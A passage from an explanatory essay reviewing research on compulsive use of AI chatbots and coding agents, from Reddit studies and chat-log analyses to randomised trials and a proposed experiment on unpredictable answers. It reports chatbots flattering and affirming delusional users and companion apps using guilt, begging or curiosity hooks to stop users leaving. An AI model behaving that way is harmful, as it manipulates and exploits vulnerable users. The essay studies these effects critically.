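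These numbers are very small, and people who recover may be more likely to write about what they did. Still, the pattern fits Hochman and Erev's finding that the effect of a reward depends on the alternative. It also suggests that roleplayers wanted the stories themselves, since they could get much of the same pleasure by writing in a notebook.

Teenagers have posted similar accounts. Researchers at Drexel University analysed 318 Reddit posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17 and wrote about relying too much on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. According to the university's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, about a quarter of the posts mentioned using it for emotional or psychological support, and just over 5 per cent mentioned creative work or entertainment. Some of the teenagers reported lost sleep, trouble at school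 and strained relationships.

The Drexel team found all six components of a widely used model of behavioural addiction, which the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed in 2005. The components are preoccupation (which he calls salience), conflict, withdrawal, relapse, using the activity to change one's mood, and tolerance, or needing more of the activity for the same effect. Shen and colleagues used the same model but did not see tolerance in its usual form. Their users tended to open more conversations and bring the chatbot new kinds of problems, rather than needing more and more hours.

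The two teams also defined some of the same terms differently. The Drexel team used "conflict" to mean wanting to continue while feeling bad about it, whereas Shen and colleagues used it to mean that chatbot use interfered with other tasks and impaired normal functioning. A boy who feels guilty about using a chatbot for an hour a day would meet Drexel's definition but not necessarily the other. The Drexel team also selected posts about overreliance, so they could be expected to find signs of it. Their study is better evidence that some teenagers want to stop and struggle to than that they have a clinical addiction.

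### Late nights with coding agents

Programmers are especially fond of the slot-machine comparison. Many now use coding agents, and some have stayed up far too late doing so. Their accounts describe what happened to them, and the comparison is their hypothesis about why.

Thomas offers the most developed version of that hypothesis. She starts from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task that suits one's skills and gives clear feedback. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for a harmful imitation, in which a player is just as absorbed but gains nothing from it. Thomas argues that coding with agents can produce dark flow, because bugs stay hidden and users feel more in control than they are. In her view, watching an agent work and seeing how much code it produces can have the same effect as a slot machine's celebratory noises.

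Her main example is Armin Ronacher, the programmer who built many tools and hardly used them. He also wrote that he did not sleep when he first got hooked on Claude, and he called his post "agent psychosis". Ronacher is an experienced developer, so inexperience is unlikely to explain his behavior. But one man's memory cannot separate the effect of the rewards from the excitement of a powerful new tool.

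Dark flow may also require a different reward schedule from the one the slot-machine comparison suggests. If a programmer feels good about nearly every batch of code because its faults are still hidden, her rewards are almost continuous. Suppose her company gave her automatic tests that showed at once which batches worked. On Thomas's account, this should reduce her absorption, because the losses would no longer look like wins. On the intermittent-reward account, it might increase it, because she would now see both successes and failures. Nobody seems to have tried this with agents, and she might keep working in either case because the tool is useful.

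LeadDev, a software-engineering publication, interviewed nearly a dozen professional and amateur developers for *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026). They described a "slot machine" effect, and several had disrupted their sleep. One, a security architect called Chuck, codes into the early morning and sometimes naps in his car during the working day. Dhyey Mavani, an AI researcher at Amherst College, attributed the late nights to "constant, unpredictable micro-rewards".

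Other people in the same article gave reasons that have little to do with unpredictability. Bhavin Sheth, who runs a software company, said he used to stop when he got stuck and now keeps moving. He said he loses track of time most easily when things are working, which is nearly the opposite of chasing a win after a string of losses. Naz Avo, another founder, skipped sleep because he had not used up his daily allowance on the tools. Chuck wanted to build his ideas before somebody else did. LeadDev also points to employers who want visible results from their spending on AI.

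Avo made a rule of closing his laptop at 6pm, and Sheth set himself a fixed stopping time. Both say it helped, and Avo thinks his work improved. People with a severe compulsion usually can't end it with a simple rule, so these two may have had a milder problem of self-control, like the phone users who accepted limits on their screen time. Chuck's case sounds more serious. We can't tell from the article how many programmers stop work without needing a rule, because a reporter who looks for exhausted programmers will find some even if most have no trouble stopping.

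### Logs of delusional conversations

Chat logs record what the person and the chatbot wrote, so they avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Some users believed that they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others that the chatbot was conscious. One of the 19 died by suicide.

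The researchers drew up 28 codes for message content, such as a declaration of love or a claim that the chatbot is sentient. A language model applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560, it agreed with the majority of human raters about 78 per cent of the time. Chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70 per cent of their messages, and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 per cent.

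The chatbots flattered these users often, so if flattery was a reward, it probably felt dependable. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. A reward that so often follows a particular kind of message could well reinforce it, but the logs cannot show that it did. Researchers would have to withhold the chatbot's affection and see whether users expressed romantic interest less often.

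Moore and colleagues also asked which messages came before long conversations. For each message, their regression predicted how many more would follow:

log(messages remaining) = *a* + *b* × *code* + *c* × *position*

Here *code* is 1 if the message contains the feature and 0 otherwise, and *position* is how far through the conversation the message comes. Because the left side is a logarithm, the predicted number of remaining messages is e^*b* times as large when the message has the feature, so *b* = 0.69 means a doubling. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the remaining conversation was more than twice as long. Claims that the chatbot was sentient were also followed by longer conversations.

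The regression does not show that romantic messages keep people talking, because it would give the same result if romantic conversations were long for other reasons. Suppose a user has a romantic conversation of 200 messages with a chatbot and a conversation of 14 messages about a tax form. Halfway through, 100 messages remain in the romantic conversation and 7 in the other. In the regression, this difference would appear as an effect of romance, even if the romantic conversation would have been just as long without any declarations of love. The real conversations varied at least this much in length, with a median of 14 messages and a mean of about 82.

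Moore and colleagues accept that romantic talk could either promote heavy use or result from it. They also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they had no untroubled users for comparison, and a chatbot may flatter those users just as much. The logs do show that people who came to serious harm had received a great deal of affirmation. This makes steady reward a plausible contributor, but it doesn't particularly support a role for unpredictable reward, which the researchers did not measure.

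### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, such as signs of loneliness, affection towards the chatbot and possible dependence on it. No person read the conversations.

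They focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice feature, comparing a random sample of them with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. For most of the roughly 6,000 power users whose conversations were mainly in English, most of the signs appeared rarely or never. They appeared regularly for the top tenth, and for a small number of people some of them appeared in more than half of all conversations. In the team's survey, which received 4,076 replies, power users were slightly more likely than the others to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend.

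This is useful evidence about how emotional use is distributed. The people most at risk would not show up in averages, because nearly everyone else uses the product for ordinary tasks. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a pattern that affected one in a thousand would have affected more than 400,000 people.

The researchers followed the power users for up to three months to see whether emotional signs became more common. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with such signs stayed level or fell for most people and rose for a minority. If chatting gradually conditioned people to seek emotional rewards, one might expect the share to rise for more of them. But people entered the group on one of their heaviest days of use, when they may have been unusually upset or excited, so some decline was likely anyway. Any conditioning might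 also have happened before the tracking began.

Phang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rising minority were responding to the model or to events in their lives. A woman whose husband has just left her may start confiding in ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to how it answers. This is one reason the same team also ran a month-long experiment.

The software measured emotional language, not compulsion or reward schedules. It would have missed a man who regenerated a picture sixty times without expressing any feeling. OpenAI could in principle use its records to check whether people who received answers of more variable quality early on later made more retries on tasks that were plainly failing. That would still be a correlation, since people with harder tasks get more variable answers, but it would measure the behaviour that the slot-machine comparison is about.

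### Companion users and their well-being

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the research on 4 August 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026). The details that follow are from the revised preprint.

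In the study, 11.8 per cent of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51 per cent used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe their favourite one, and 93 per cent of those who donated chats had at least one companionship conversation. A questionnaire that asks only for the main reason will therefore miss much of how people use chatbots.

People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being on the whole. Those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users who used them equally intensively (coefficient −0.48). The difference was larger among people who used chatbots more or confided in them more.

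Among people with other main reasons for use, well-being was 0.30 higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Among companion users, the slope was almost exactly zero (0.30 − 0.31), so heavier use was not associated with lower well-being. However, companion users' well-being was 0.30 lower for each standard deviation of willingness to confide (0.08 − 0.38).

Both results depend on the about 133 people (11.8 per cent) who named companionship as their main reason. When the researchers instead identified companion users from their descriptions of the relationship, those users still had lower well-being, but neither intensity nor confiding reliably changed the size of the difference.

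Figures that seem to show companion chatbots making people unhappy could also arise through reverse causation, in which unhappy people turn to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone. Of its 1,000 users, 200 are lonely and have a well-being of 3 points, while the other 800 are not lonely and have a well-being of 5. Thirty per cent of the lonely users and 7.5 per cent of the others use the chatbot mainly for company, which makes 60 from each group. Those 120 users would average 4 points, and the remaining 880 would average about 4.7.

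| | Lonely users | Other users | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly companionship | 60 | 60 | 4.00 |
| Mainly something else | 140 | 740 | 4.68 |

In this example, companion users score 0.68 points lower although the chatbot has done them no harm. Even if it had raised the well-being of the 60 lonely companion users by half a point, companion users as a group would average 4.25 and still look worse off. The real questionnaire makes this problem more likely because three of its six items asked about loneliness, social support and belonging. A person who seeks out a chatbot because she has nobody to talk to therefore starts with a low score.

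Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot establish causality. They found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which is consistent with reverse causation. But using chatbots this way did not seem to weaken the link between a small social circle and low well-being, so the survey gives no sign that the chatbots made up for missing friends.

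Selection is a separate problem that affects a finding more closely related to conditioning. People who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensively. The researchers note that this would fit a cycle of reinforcement, in which use leads to more use. But the survey included only people who were still using the service. If a service has 50 keen users who spend an hour a day on it and 50 casual users who spend ten minutes, the average is 35 minutes. If only 40 of the keen users and 10 of the casual ones remain a year later, the average rises to 50 minutes, even though nobody has increased their use.

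Selection can also hide harm. If the people a chatbot hurt most have deleted it, a survey of current users will make it look safer than it is. Following the same people from their first week, including those who leave, would solve much of this problem. It would not entirely rule out reverse causation, since a person's life can get worse just before she starts using the chatbot more.

### Does chatbot addiction exist?

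Some researchers think the field has been too quick to use clinical terms. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of human bonds with robots and chatbots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They concluded that people form meaningful connections with these products, but that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the standards they used.

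In psychology, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, feels safe enough with them to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. The standard for addiction resembles WHO's criteria for gaming disorder. By these standards, using a chatbot for reassurance every evening is not in itself an attachment or an addiction. The distinction matters because a researcher could describe the same users as dependent or as helped. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent also felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot.

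The review has weaknesses. The team no longer had its original search records, so it had to recheck the included studies. The final 12 are not a complete set, and two were preprints. The studies covered robots and older, scripted chatbots as well as current ones, and a shortage of evidence about those products does not show that nobody is addicted to a modern chatbot.

Shen and colleagues take the opposite view, saying that the Reddit entries they studied are evidence of chatbot addiction as a distinct behavioural phenomenon. They offer the entries as an answer to critics who had found too little proof of harm or impaired functioning. The review by Impram and colleagues covered research from 2010 to 2025, before Shen's team presented its study at CHI.

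*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026), a viewpoint article by clinicians, proposes that heavy chatbot use can work like a behavioural addiction and interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. It draws on early clinical observations and explains how such a disorder might work, but does not show that the disorder exists.

The strongest parallel with withdrawal comes from Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, after which users on its Reddit forum reacted with grief, anger and distress. A review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, compares these reactions to withdrawal and suggests that chatbot use can produce patterns similar to behavioural addiction, even if clinicians could not diagnose one. Distress at losing the feature is consistent with dependence, but it does not prove addiction, since people also grieve when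 a friend moves away.

Part of the dispute is about how much self-reports can prove. Impram and colleagues want evidence that meets strict definitions, while Shen and colleagues matched people's descriptions to the components of addiction. The posts are fairly persuasive evidence that some people use chatbots compulsively. A few truthful accounts would be enough to establish that. Dozens of users independently described failed attempts to stop or damage to their daily lives, and it is unlikely that all of them were mistaken.

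A forum post rarely contains enough detail to apply WHO's tests of impairment and duration, which a diagnosis would require. A clinician could interview the person, speak to the family and check whether the problem lasted. Dagnino and colleagues found that some researchers have applied the DSM's criteria for behavioural addictions to AI products, but a questionnaire based on those criteria cannot replace a clinician's interview.

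The word "distinct" is even harder to justify. In 22 of the Reddit entries, users mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so excessive that it interferes with daily life. One said it had long been a problem and that Character.AI had made it far more intense. Another 23 entries mentioned loneliness, and 23 involved compulsive sexual use, sometimes by people who already had trouble with pornography. A psychiatrist who saw one of these users would have to decide whether the chatbot had caused a new disorder or worsened an existing one, and might treat the two quite differently.

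## Randomised experiments with AI systems

A randomised experiment can show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots, which surveys and chat logs cannot. Chance decides who gets which version of a chatbot, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Researchers have randomised a chatbot's voice, its warmth and its reply to a goodbye, and found that some of these choices change how long people stay and how attached they feel. None of these experiments varied how predictable the chatbot's answers were.

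### Time spent with ChatGPT

Alongside their study of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one kind of conversation: anything they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were grateful for) or a set impersonal topic (such as how historical events shaped technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that does harm.

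The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

Participants chose how long to chat, so the link with time spent does not come from the random assignment. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, which accounts for people who were already lonely in the first week but not for those who became lonely later in the month and chatted more because of it. The starting scores for dependence and problematic use also came after a week with the chatbot, so they already included any attachment formed by then.

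A March 2025 version of the paper did report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. That comparison undoes much of the benefit of randomisation, because the voices made people chat for longer. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness, people who aren't lonely chat for four minutes by text and six by voice, and lonely people chat for two minutes longer in either case. Among people who chat for six minutes, the text users would be lonely and the voice users would not, so voice would appear to reduce loneliness.

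The effect of voice on time spent offers a rough check on whether longer use is harmful. People randomly assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, about 40 per cent more than the 4.4 minutes for text, and did not end up detectably worse off. This is weak evidence of safety, because two extra minutes a day is very little and the voice may have had benefits that hid a small harm. A better test would randomise the time itself, for example by letting some people chat for an hour a day and others for ten minutes.

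All the groups used the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so the trial did not compare reward schedules. Participants were also told to come back every day, so the trial could not show who would have returned unasked.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Warmth is a reward that a chatbot can supply in every message. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a way to set its strength precisely. A chat model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained one more list of numbers, a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. They then added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights Meta has published:

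new activations = *A* + λ × *v*

Here *A* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, talked about supposed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers also used doses of −0.5 and 0.5. In further tests, simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner. These requests hardly changed the steered chatbot's warmth, but they shifted it by about four points on a ten-point scale when the researchers set the manner with written instructions instead.

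In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and were surveyed again a month later.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more. So people tired slightly of the warm chatbots, but at least half of the narrowing came from their getting used to the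 cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold versions.

Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warmer ones. Users of the warm versions also ended the month 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, while people who had only a single conversation showed no such effect a month later. Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than at the warmest setting. In every group, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

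Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking (the pleasure something gives) and wanting (the drive to seek it out). Pleasure can explain why a person who enjoys a chatbot keeps going back to it. If she goes back just as often after the pleasure has faded, something else must be drawing her, possibly compulsion.

People can want something without liking it for reasons other than compulsion. They may want to see a dentist, for example, or want advice from a chatbot that they find tedious. Compulsion also does not require a gap between wanting and liking, since a gambler can enjoy every spin and still wish he had gone home hours ago. A gap between wanting and liking rules out enjoyment as the explanation for continued use, but a claim of compulsion also needs evidence that the person meant to stop and came to harm.

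The researchers looked for the gap within individuals by fitting one trend to each person's ratings of the chatbot and another to their sadness at the end of each week.

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers say the 23 per cent whose liking fell while their sadness rose showed signals of dependency. Warmth made this pattern more common, with one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, which, with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, implies a rise from roughly 21 to 25 per cent. Most of the people who showed this pattern with a warm chatbot would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too. There was one extra case for every 11 people who had both a warm chatbot and personal conversations, compared with those who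 had neither.

These figures probably overstate how common dependency was. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 could count as dependent. The average rise in sadness also came mainly from the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, and people can be sad about losing something without being dependent on it.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. The researchers scheduled the sessions and paid people to attend, so participants could not show a growing desire for the chatbot by opening it more often. The trial's best behavioural measure came at the end, when participants could either finish at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, but on average participants were not significantly more likely to do so with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

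In the trial, warmth increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. Each participant's chatbot kept the same warmth setting for all four weeks, although individual replies still varied. This favours the view that a fairly steady reward is enough to create attachment.

### Staying after a goodbye

Researchers can use a goodbye to a chatbot as a sign that the user means to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations with two newer ones. People said goodbye more often after longer conversations.

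The researchers then checked how six companion apps responded to a farewell. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and said it was leaving. Two coders read 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to use guilt, curiosity or pressure to make the user stay.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
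| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4 per cent for the first five apps and about 31 per cent when Flourish, a wellness app, is included. The audit recorded only what the apps wrote, so it cannot show whether the companies intended these replies or the models learned them in training.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics worked by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie. Each participant then had to say goodbye, and the researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply. After that, participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

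| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hinted that there was one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretended to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complained of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protested that the user was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begged the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 |

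Every tactic made people stay longer than the polite reply did. The paper summarises the largest effect as a rise in engagement of up to 14 times. That figure is closest to the increase in messages, while time spent rose about sixfold. Both increases were from a very low starting point, and the most effective tactic kept people less than 90 seconds longer.

Participants' ratings of enjoyment and guilt did not account for the extra use under any tactic. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger was associated with more messages and more words under every tactic, but not with more time, which suggests that people sent a quick rebuke and left. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so whether they had stayed may have partly influenced their answers. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence because it compared average feelings between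 randomly assigned groups. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so the effect did not require a long relationship.

Coders also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the manipulative messages. In three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving. Replying after saying goodbye need not mean that people had lost control or were acting against their own intentions. The experimenters had told everyone to say goodbye, whether or not they wanted to stop, and 43 per cent of those who replied did so politely.

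The experiment is also unlikely to have conditioned participants, because conditioning requires repeated experience of consequences and each participant got only one manipulative reply. The hint worked more like the buzz of a phone, by suggesting that a reply would now bring something interesting. If an app hinted like this every evening but only occasionally had something worth hearing, the user would be on an intermittent schedule. She might learn to linger after each goodbye or to ignore the hints.

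Such an app might not lose many users by trying. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The begging and the imaginary arm-grabbing made them considerably more inclined to give up the app, but the hint did not.

### Lucky and unlucky images

Because image generation involves luck, researchers can use it to study chance rewards without arranging them. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) asked people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the more capable DALL-E 3. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image was among the top fifth. The final sample contained 1,893 people.

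The main result confirms that users can change their odds through wording. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, only about half of that advantage appeared. The other half came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the better model could do.

An appendix examines luck. The researchers generated ten more images from each prompt and used software to score how closely each one matched the target. They then compared the image that the participant had seen with this set:

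*z* = (score of the image seen − average score of the ten) / standard deviation of the ten

Suppose the ten images average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A participant who sees an image scoring 0.74 is lucky (*z* = 1), and one who sees an image scoring 0.66 is unlucky (*z* = −1). Because each image is compared with others from the same prompt, *z* depends on chance rather than on the writer's skill. The researchers counted *z* above 0.45 as lucky and *z* below −0.45 as unlucky, which would put about a third of normally distributed results in each group.

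After a lucky image, people stayed closer to the prompt that had produced it than after an unlucky one. They more often kept the entire old prompt in the new one, and their prompts were about 0.3 words longer for each unit of *z*. Their next image was also better. The effect faded quickly, and luck on the first prompt had no reliable influence on how people wrote or performed over the rest of the session.

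Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing chance rewards from an AI system, and its result resembles Thorndike's law of effect. A good outcome made people more likely to repeat what they had just done, even though the improvement came from luck rather than their wording. The same mechanism could lead a user to believe in a magic phrase.

But it was also sensible to learn from these images. A participant saw only one image per prompt and could not tell a good prompt from a lucky draw. If she had no other information, her best estimate of the prompt's quality would be

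average prompt + *w* × (score of her image − average prompt), where *w* = σ<sub>p</sub>² / (σ<sub>p</sub>² + σ<sub>l</sub>²).

Here σ<sub>p</sub> is how much prompts differ in quality and σ<sub>l</sub> is how much results vary by luck. The formula assumes that both follow a normal distribution. If the two are equal, *w* is one half, and she should credit her prompt with half of any surprise. Jahani and colleagues suggest that people may give too much weight to random variation, but showing this would require evidence that people reacted more strongly than *w* justifies. Their next images may have been better simply because luck had encouraged them to refine a prompt, which was usually more successful than starting again.

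The experiment cannot show whether luck makes people persist, because everyone had to submit ten prompts to get paid. The researchers also excluded people who stopped before the tenth prompt or sent the same one five times in a row, about 130 in total. Those rules suit a study of how people write prompts, but they remove the behaviour that matters most here.

The data might still help test whether good images reinforce prompting. The analysis covered only each person's first ten prompts, but participants submitted about twelve on average, so many continued when they no longer had to. Researchers could check whether a lucky tenth image made an eleventh prompt more likely, as it should if good images reinforce prompting. If people were instead searching for an image good enough to win the bonus, a lucky one would often give them less reason to continue, because only their best image counted.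 But a lucky image might also persuade someone that the bonus was within reach, so an increase would not be conclusive evidence of reinforcement.

### Developers who felt faster

Programmers can misjudge whether an AI tool has helped them. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew, and researchers randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent. They felt 20 per cent faster with it but were 19 per cent slower. A participant's account on domenic.me gives the range of uncertainty for the slowdown as 2 to 40 per cent.

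The trial measured how long tasks took, not whether feeling faster made developers use AI more. Its result is also dated, because it tested the tools of early 2025. METR (2026), the research group that ran the trial, did a follow-up with later tools, and the estimates suggested a speedup instead of a slowdown. Developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

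Both ranges include no effect, and METR believes the true time savings could be much higher. More and more developers had refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI, and others may have kept certain tasks out of the trial. A participant in the original trial admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to withholding some tasks because they felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

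Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 25 per cent of her time. If she keeps those five tasks out of the trial because they are the ones she most wants AI for, the trial will show no saving. According to birchtree.me's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, the research group thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

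The refusals may be a sign of dependence, if some developers could no longer manage without AI, but people can also have practical reasons to refuse. An accountant could reasonably turn down a job that banned spreadsheets, because the work would take longer for the same money. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour, compared with $150 in the original, which gave people another reason to decline.

The refusals matter for studies of compulsive use because the people most attached to an assistant are the least likely to join an experiment that might take it away. An experiment on reward schedules can avoid this problem by giving everyone an assistant and varying only how it behaves.

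### How to test unpredictability itself

Such an experiment would have to make answers less predictable without making them better or worse on average. It could recruit adults who already use an AI assistant most days and give each of them an assistant to use for eight weeks. A single session would not be enough, because the chatbot ratings in Kirk's study changed a good deal between the first session and the twentieth. Participants would be paid for filling in surveys but not for using the assistant, so that every visit was their own choice.

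For each request, software would generate several answers and rank them. Chance would assign each participant to one of three groups:

- **Reliable:** every request gets an answer of middling quality.
- **Random:** a virtual coin toss decides whether a request gets an excellent answer or a poor one.
- **Alternating:** excellent and poor answers take turns, and participants know it.

The alternating group gets the same mix of good and poor answers as the random group, but in a predictable order. If the two groups behave alike, the cause is variation in quality rather than unpredictability. Some people in the alternating group would save trivial questions for the poor turns, so the researchers would need to check that the answers were still worth about the same to each group.

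Two sets of answers with the same average score from the software might not be equally useful. If a middling answer is good enough to finish the job, two of them are worth more than one brilliant answer and one useless one. In a pilot study, researchers could ask people how much time each answer had saved them, then adjust the quality of the answers until the average time saved was equal.

Researchers would also have to remove the sensible reason for retrying, which is that a user can discard poor answers and keep excellent ones. So for most of the experiment, repeating a request, even with slightly different wording, would return the same answer, and all participants would know this.

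Three kinds of behaviour would matter most.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Return visits | Count how often each person opens the assistant without a reminder |
| Retries after failure | In the last week, disable one kind of task, explain convincingly that no attempt can succeed, and count the attempts that follow |
| Use against stated intention | Ask each morning when the person wants to stop that day, record any use after that time, and ask the next day whether she regrets it |

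The researchers would also ask about lost sleep, missed work and neglected friends, because using an assistant for ten minutes longer than planned does not amount to compulsion. They would interpret all the outcomes together.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The random group returns more, retries longer, overruns its intentions and comes to more harm than both other groups | Unpredictable answers can condition compulsive use |
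| The random group retries longer after failure but does not otherwise differ | Unpredictability delays giving up, as in laboratory extinction, without causing compulsion |
| The random group returns more but stops when it meant to | Unpredictability makes the assistant more engaging |
| The reliable group returns more and stops when it meant to | People prefer an assistant they can count on |
| The reliable group returns more, overruns its intentions and comes to more harm | Steady rewards are the greater risk |
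| The groups hardly differ, and the estimates are precise | Unpredictability matters little for ordinary users, and heavy use has other causes |

Precision would take a large sample. Suppose 20 per cent of people in the reliable group regularly overrun their intentions, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 25 per cent in the random group. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number needed in each group is about

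7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

Three groups would need about 3,300 people, slightly fewer than took part in Kirk's two trials. A trial of that size might still miss an effect confined to a small, vulnerable minority. If 1 per cent of users became compulsive with reliable answers and 2 per cent with random ones, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 people per group.

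Researchers would learn as much from participants who leave as from those who stay. In Hochman and Erev's experiments, variable rewards drove people away when they had a good alternative, and nearly everyone in this experiment could switch to another assistant. The researchers should therefore record participants who stop as making no visits, instead of dropping them from the analysis, and ask participants to record their use of other products. They should also avoid giving poor answers to questions about health, money or law, and end the experiment early for anyone whose sleep or work begins to suffer.

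## What training rewards and what users are rewarded for

A researcher can make an assistant unpredictable on purpose by letting a coin toss decide whether each answer is good. Training could in principle produce the same pattern in a commercial product without anyone intending it, if a model scored higher by occasionally disappointing its users. How likely this is depends on what developers score, including whether they count what users do days or weeks later.

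### How a high score changes a model

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring answers more common. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. An idealised update looks like this:

new *p*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × e^(η × *s*(*y*)) / *Z*

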